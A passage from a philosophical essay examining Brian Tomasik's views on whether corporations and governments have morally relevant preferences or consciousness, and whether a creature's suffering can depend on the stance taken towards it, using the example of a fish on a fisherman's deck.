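Large systems raise a different difficulty, because a group can have preferences that none of its members has, as in the hiring committee example. If satisfying preferences is what matters, a company's preferences might matter in addition to those of its staff. Oesterheld's sum would include them, since it covers every structure that fits some goal. Tomasik notes that economists model a profit-maximising firm much like a utility-maximising consumer, and often use the same equation for the firm's output and the consumer's satisfaction. The shared equation alone shows little, since the same equation can describe a pendulum and an electrical circuit, but firms and states also pursue goals over many years and change their plans when they meet obstacles.

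Giving companies and governments moral weight of their own would count some interests twice. If a firm failed, we would add up the losses to its employees and owners and then add another loss for the firm itself. Tomasik says he doesn't care about companies or governments apart from the people in them, though he isn't sure he would still hold this view on reflection. He feels more sympathy for imaginary aliens that want only to calculate digits of π, even if they are not conscious. He suspects this is because he can imagine being an alien more easily than being a corporation, which explains his attitude but doesn't justify it.

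On the middle position, a firm could have preferences without mattering in its own right, because it feels nothing. But defenders of this position would have to explain how they know that it feels nothing. Schwitzgebel argued in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that the United States as a whole has the features materialists usually associate with consciousness, such as taking in information, monitoring oneself and responding flexibly. Tomasik replies that asking whether the country is really conscious is as confused as asking whether a falling tree really makes a sound when nobody hears it. He adds, more usefully, that the country's boundaries as an agent are unclear. If you sent the United States a question, one official would write the reply with her own brain. The country would be a more convincing agent if it composed the answer collectively.

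### Whether mattering can depend on a description

Many people will feel that whether the fish on the deck matters can't depend on which stance we take towards it. One of Tomasik's friends raised a version of this objection, which appears on Reducing Suffering. The friend argued that if someone called your pain behaviour "pleasure behaviour", you wouldn't think they had merely adopted a new vocabulary. Tomasik agrees, but says this is because the word "pain" also expresses an attitude, so someone who renames your pain is threatening to treat you differently.

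He also argues that realism would not help. If physicists discovered a pain particle that was present whenever anyone suffered, we would still have to decide to care about it, and caring about a particle seems no less arbitrary than caring about a pattern of brain activity. It would not help if pain were non-physical either. If the only non-physical thing in the universe were the feeling of putting your foot into silly putty, you would still think other things were worth caring about.

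This is a good reply to anyone who thinks pain matters because it is fundamental. But most realists think it matters because of how it feels, and a particle with no feel would not interest them. The reply also doesn't address their objection to Tomasik's definition, in the same essay, of a conscious emotion as a physical operation that he cares about morally. A fisherman who doesn't care about fish could adopt the same definition and truthfully say that the fish on his deck has no conscious emotions. Tomasik would say that he and the fisherman agree about what is happening in the fish and differ only in their attitudes. That follows from his general view that no moral judgement is true independently of what people care about.

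The rest of his account of feelings doesn't depend on that view. Byrne's parallel with ethics shows how someone could treat suffering as an attribution without letting each speaker decide what it means. The standard could be what an informed and impartial judge would count as suffering. Such a judge would have no reason to ignore alarm signals, stress hormones and escape attempts just because they occurred in a fish. The fisherman would then be wrong about the fish, whatever he cared about.
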